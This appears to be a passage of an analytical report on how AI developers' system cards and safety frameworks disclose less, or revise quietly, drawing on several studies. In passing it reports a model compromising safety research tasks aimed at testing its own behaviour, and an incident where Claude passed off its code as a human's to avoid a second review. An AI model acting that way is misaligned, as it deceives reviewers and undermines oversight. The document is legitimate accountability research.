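Readers can notice an omission only if they know what an earlier card or a rival's card contained, so the best evidence comes from researchers who compare many documents. They have found that developers report less than they used to on several subjects, including bias, environmental impact and training data. Few of these omissions followed criticism of what was left out. Competition, legal risk and lack of interest explain most of them at least as well as criticism does.

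### What CAISS found in the Fable 5 card

A team led by Michael Riegler at the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), at the Simula research laboratory in Norway, compared Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *The Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 System card: A Detailed Analysis*, listed on Simula's *CAISS reports* page, examines how much Anthropic disclosed and how much of it an outsider could check. The researchers did not test the models.

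Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a summary of the study, reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on Anthropic's internal test software, private evaluation methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public interface doesn't offer. CAISS found similar practices across the industry. When Simula published the summary, outsiders couldn't run any tests on these models, because Anthropic had shut them down for everyone to comply with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them.

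CAISS also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training, so its score partly reflects memory. Anthropic still disclosed more than OpenAI or Google did about contamination and about how its model compared with competitors' models, so a ranking of the companies would not have shown this reduction.

The UK AI Security Institute made the most serious finding, that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its own behaviour. CAISS considered this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed. The result is in the card's section on the institute's alignment testing, which starts on page 129, but Anthropic did not mention it in the executive summary, which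 calls Mythos 5 "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8" in tests of its behaviour. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the level of misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8".

Both statements may be accurate, since Anthropic's headline covers many kinds of behaviour and a large change in one might barely affect the total. The sevenfold figure is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, which Simula's summary leaves out. A rise from 1% to 7% would be alarming, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would affect about one task in 140. Either rise deserved a sentence in the executive summary, because a model that undermines safety research makes every other safety result less reliable.

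The criticism is less convincing for two other regressions that CAISS identified. Anthropic reported in the executive summary that the model had become worse at handling conversations about self-harm. It added that changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) in its own app had largely dealt with the problem. Those changes would not help people who use the model through another company's product.

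CAISS also wrote that the model had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. In the executive summary, Anthropic highlighted the best result yet on an outside company's prompt injection benchmark. It also wrote that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on tests of coding and computer use. A careful reader could infer that Mythos 5 did worse than one of them, but most would remember the benchmark result.

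CAISS also objected to the hidden safeguard in Fable 5. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a forum post, Anthropic left this safeguard out of the launch announcement, which described three others. Many more people read a launch announcement than a system card, so the omission may have played down the safeguard more effectively than anything in the card.

According to CAISS, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 contains comparable safety regressions. This makes it less likely that Anthropic's reporting was a reaction to its own critics. Every company wants a launch to go well, which alone would explain why the best results come first.

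### The transparency index

The broadest measure of disclosure by AI companies is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. It scores each company on 100 indicators, on subjects from training data to economic impact. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40, down from 58 a year earlier. The project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the 2025 average as 41. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

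The fall overstates how much disclosure declined, because the researchers changed both the indicators and the companies they scored. They added indicators on data acquisition, usage data and monitoring, and made several existing ones harder to meet. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. All four finished in the bottom half, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

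A rough calculation shows how much difference the newcomers made. Thirteen companies with an average of 40 have 520 points between them. If the four newcomers averaged 20, they would have 80 of those points, and the other nine would average about 49. On that assumption, the newcomers account for half of the 18-point fall. Even if Alibaba and DeepSeek had scored zero, the other nine would average only about 55, which is still below 58. (The 2024 average also included some companies that the 2025 edition left out, so the comparison isn't exact.)

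The remaining decline could come from the harder indicators or from companies disclosing less. To find out, someone would have to score the 2025 documents on the 2024 indicators. Harder indicators alone seem unlikely to explain why Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. But the 2025 average was 4 points higher than the 2023 average, despite the harder indicators.

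The index also scores companies rather than system cards, so a company could report its safety tests in more detail and still lose points for disclosing less about training data. The scores do show how much companies differ, since IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history. The researchers concluded that each company's own priorities matter more than industry-wide incentives.

### Bias, environmental costs and training data

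*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines the narrower question of how developers and outsiders report on a model's effects on society. It draws on 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. It covers seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

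One study found that developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and that it was declining on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously. This partly makes up for the decline, since anyone with access to a model can test it for bias. But only the developer can say with authority where the training data came from, what the model cost or how the company treated its data workers.

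The decline on bias is striking because Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card mainly to expose bias. But the sample includes a much broader range of developers than the frontier cards do. If more of the recent reports come from companies that never took much interest in bias, the average would fall even if no company had cut anything. The study also isn't fully independent of the CAISS analysis, because Riegler contributed to both. Reuel and colleagues disclose that some of the other contributors had worked on models in the sample.

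Following the same family of models over time avoids much of this problem. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) does this for what developers disclose about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. It applies 24 indicators from the transparency index to 41 entries, each a model or a group of related models. It then compares successive releases in ten families, making 24 comparisons in total.

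The score fell in 11 comparisons, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. Developers lost credit for an indicator 38 times and gained it 28 times. This is only moderate evidence of a general decline, because if rises and falls were equally likely, at least 11 of the 17 score changes would be falls about one time in six.

Some changes also don't show in the total scores. Llama 3.1 scored higher than Llama 2 because Meta explained more about how it processed the data, but Meta no longer met the indicators on the mix of languages and its use of user data. OLMo 3 scored 17 out of 24, the same as OLMo 2, after gaining three indicators and losing three.

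Islam and Zaman studied only models whose weights anyone can download, so their results don't cover Claude, Gemini or most of OpenAI's models. They also gave a later release credit for information in an earlier report only if the developer had stated that it still applied. That rule is sensible for someone who needs to know about the later model, but some of the 38 losses may be cases in which the developer didn't repeat information that was still true. ChatGPT produced the first set of scores, and both researchers then checked all of them. The second researcher to check could see the existing scores, which may have made disagreement less likely.

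### Four kinds of absence

An item can be missing from a card for four reasons that look the same to someone who reads only that card.

| Kind of absence | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never reported | It was missing from earlier documents too | The dated version of GPT-5 that OpenAI tested |
| Dropped | An earlier document had it and no current one does | The named sources and proportions in Llama 1's training data |
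| Moved | Another current document has it | Anthropic's full argument about alignment risk, now in its risk report |
| Withheld for security | The developer marks the gap and explains the danger | Redactions in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, though some may protect trade secrets |

If developers have never reported an item, its absence isn't evidence that criticism made the cards worse. The undated model labels in OpenAI's GPT-5 card are one example. Abraham and Bucknall also found that outsiders can't tell which version of OpenAI's usage policies applied to the system OpenAI tested. Environmental impact mostly belongs in this category too. Stanford HAI reports that ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information on energy, carbon emissions or water, and the ten include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

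Sometimes a card mentions a subject without reporting anything a reader could check. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic wrote that it works only with data platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation" for workers, but it gave no rates of pay. Whether researchers count this subject as covered depends on whether they require evidence or only a mention.

Companies have moved material out of system cards more often as they publish more kinds of documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes eight numbered claims about the danger from misaligned models and discusses them over almost 40 pages. It also has an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models. In the September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic explained its higher rating of this risk in one sentence and referred readers to the report, which contains far more than a card normally would.

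Moving material from a card to a risk report still has drawbacks. A risk report covers several models and comes out on its own schedule, so its argument may not fit the latest model exactly. Anthropic also redacts the public version, so information that would have been public in a card can become secret. The August report at least has a section on the scope of its redactions, so readers know that some material is missing.

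### Why reading only the cards can mislead

Mistaking information that was moved to another document for information that was dropped can reverse a study's conclusion. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) studied 26 models that can write code. It scored the evidence on 20 ethical subjects, such as consent, fair pay and energy use, out of 5, first using only the model cards and then adding the documents the cards link to, such as technical papers.

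| | Cards only | Cards and linked documents |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 5 | 1.77 | 2.82 |
| Large falls between releases | 14 | 7 |
| Large rises between releases | 7 | 16 |

Someone who read only the cards would have concluded that disclosure was getting worse, but the fuller set of documents showed that it was improving. Xu and colleagues found 21 large changes when they read only the cards and 23 when they read the fuller set. Only 4 of the 40 distinct changes appeared under both methods, so 17 of the 21 changes found in the cards no longer counted as large once the researchers had read everything else.

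An automated tool reported OLMo 2's energy use as missing, even though it had found the link to the model's technical paper. The paper gives a figure of 131 megawatt-hours for pretraining the smaller version.

The error is probably smaller for frontier system cards. Many of the cards Xu and colleagues studied are short web pages that leave the details to a paper, whereas Anthropic's cards contain most of their own evidence. The study also covered ethical sourcing, not dangerous capabilities, and a language model did the scoring (people annotated a sample of 230 items as a check). But Google and Anthropic now put important safety arguments in separate reports, so someone who reads only their cards could make the same error. It may even affect the CAISS analysis. Comparing cards can show that contamination details are no longer in them, but not that Anthropic has stopped publishing those details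 anywhere.

Reading more documents can also introduce errors. Xu and colleagues found linked documents that described a different version of the model or a different model. A researcher who counts these as disclosure will credit a developer with information it never gave about the model being studied.

### Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

Developers seldom announce that they have dropped something from a card, so it is hard to know whether they are less likely to announce bad changes than good ones. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured this for safety frameworks. It excludes system cards, but the same companies write both kinds of document.

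Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of seven companies' frameworks. For eight of these revisions, the company had published some account of the changes, such as a changelog or an announcement. Zhu checked whether someone who read only that account would learn that a commitment had changed and in which direction. They would have missed this for 130 of the 187 weakened commitments (70%) and 28 of the 54 strengthened ones (52%). At the rate for strengthened commitments, they would have missed about 97 of the weakened ones instead of 130.

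Under this strict standard, a company that mentioned the subject of a change but not its direction still counted as silent, and 64% of all changes went unannounced. When Zhu counted a mention of the general subject as enough, the figure was 30%. Companies therefore described many changes vaguely rather than omitting them.

In one of Zhu's examples, an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework defined a threshold for AI research as "substantially accelerating" progress and gave a doubling as an example. The company removed the example but said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. In another case, Anthropic moved commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document but did not connect the two in its account of the revision, so a reader might reasonably have thought the company had dropped the commitments.

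Anthropic is also the best counterexample, because it published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

The coding in this study needs independent confirmation, because language models did much of it and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. When two other models recoded a sample, their codes often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, though the overall pattern stayed the same.

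Zhu doesn't claim that companies hid the weakenings on purpose. The people who write a changelog may just be proud of what they added. Either way, the difference between 70% and 52% would give readers too favourable an impression. It is reasonable to suspect the same tendency in system cards, but the comparison is loose, because a framework contains standing promises, while a card describes one model and the company has no duty to repeat what the previous card said.

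### Did criticism of an item come before its removal?

If a developer dropped an item to protect itself from critics, there should be criticism of that item from before it was dropped. The table shows whether there was any for each of the main candidates.

| Item missing or played down | Earlier criticism of that item | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The section on novel safeguards in Anthropic's cards, gone by September 2026 | Yes, and it was intense | The safeguards were no longer new, or Anthropic had changed them |
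| Examples of Mythos models falling short of human researchers, gone by September 2026 | No clear case | Trade secrets, or fewer good examples |
| Contamination details in Anthropic's cards | None in Simula's summary | Cost, or competition on benchmark scores |
| The sevenfold result on safety research | None, since the result was new | A wish to launch with good news |
| Named sources of training data | Yes, mostly in the form of lawsuits | Competition |
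| Bias results and environmental costs | Yes, but critics wanted more reporting | Lack of interest, or cost |

The section on novel safeguards best meets the test, because it disappeared within three months of criticism of one of its passages. The likely motive depends on whether Fable 5.1 still restricts help with frontier AI development. If it does, Anthropic has stopped describing something that got it into trouble, but if the restriction is gone, there was nothing left to describe. People who build AI systems could find out whether it remains by using the product, since the revised safeguard notifies users.

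The case for blaming criticism is weaker for the examples of the model's shortcomings. Anthropic's June card described five incidents, including one in which Claude tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. The loudest complaints about that card concerned the hidden safeguard, and METR's earlier criticism of the evidence on automated research was a reason to publish more examples. Still, a nervous company might well prefer to leave out details like these because they attract headlines.

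Critics were still unhappy with this part of the card in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz cited METR's recent estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for this risk, and Mowshowitz wrote that readers were being "gaslit". The estimate was for a different internal model, though he considered the two reasonably close in ability. He also complained that Anthropic had not explained what higher result on its biology tests would have crossed its threshold for biological risk.

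Critics asked Anthropic for a clear criterion and didn't get one, as with OpenAI's unpublished criteria for gpt-oss. Anthropic has not removed a published number in response to criticism in this case. A company may avoid setting a clear criterion to keep its options open, which is self-protective but doesn't depend on how harshly anyone reviewed its last card.

The strongest evidence that companies withhold information to protect themselves concerns training data, but the threat comes more from courts than from people who read system cards. Xu and colleagues mention lawsuits over the use of copyrighted works in training. Reuel and colleagues suggest that some documentation formats have failed to catch on because companies worry about revealing data they may have used unlawfully.

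The Llama family fits this explanation. Islam and Zaman scored what Meta disclosed about how it obtained and processed the data for Llama 1, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The scores for obtaining data fell from 2 to 1 to 0, while the scores for processing went from 3 to 0 and back to 3. If Meta had worried mainly about competitors, it would have had good reason to keep its processing methods secret too, since a rival could copy them. The sources of the data are more useful to someone who wants to sue. But this is only one family, and across all ten families, developers lost credit for processing more often than they gained it.

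Competition is a better explanation for missing information about computing power, where Islam and Zaman counted ten losses and six gains, but it doesn't explain missing results on bias well, because those would help a rival very little.

Developers interviewed by Reuel and colleagues indicated that they give low priority to social-impact information only they can disclose, such as data on labour and infrastructure, unless it helps people adopt the product or the company needs it to comply with rules. Critics have asked for this information for years without giving companies either reason to provide it. The cost of collecting the figures is another obstacle. Neglect explains the interview responses much better than retaliation or fear does, though developers might also find neglect easier to admit.

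OLMo's developer releases its training data and code, so it had little reason to hide anything. Yet OLMo 3 no longer received credit for disclosing how much computing the final training used, who provided it and which other models it depended on. If a developer this open loses information between releases, carelessness probably explains some of the losses elsewhere too.

The test cannot detect defensive omissions made before anyone complains. After the backlash over Fable 5, a developer might leave something out because it expects criticism, and the published documents would not show this. Drafts might reveal it, and an embedded evaluator could in principle compare them with the final card. Publishing the comparison would be harder, since OpenAI treated unpublished drafts as confidential during the gpt-oss review.
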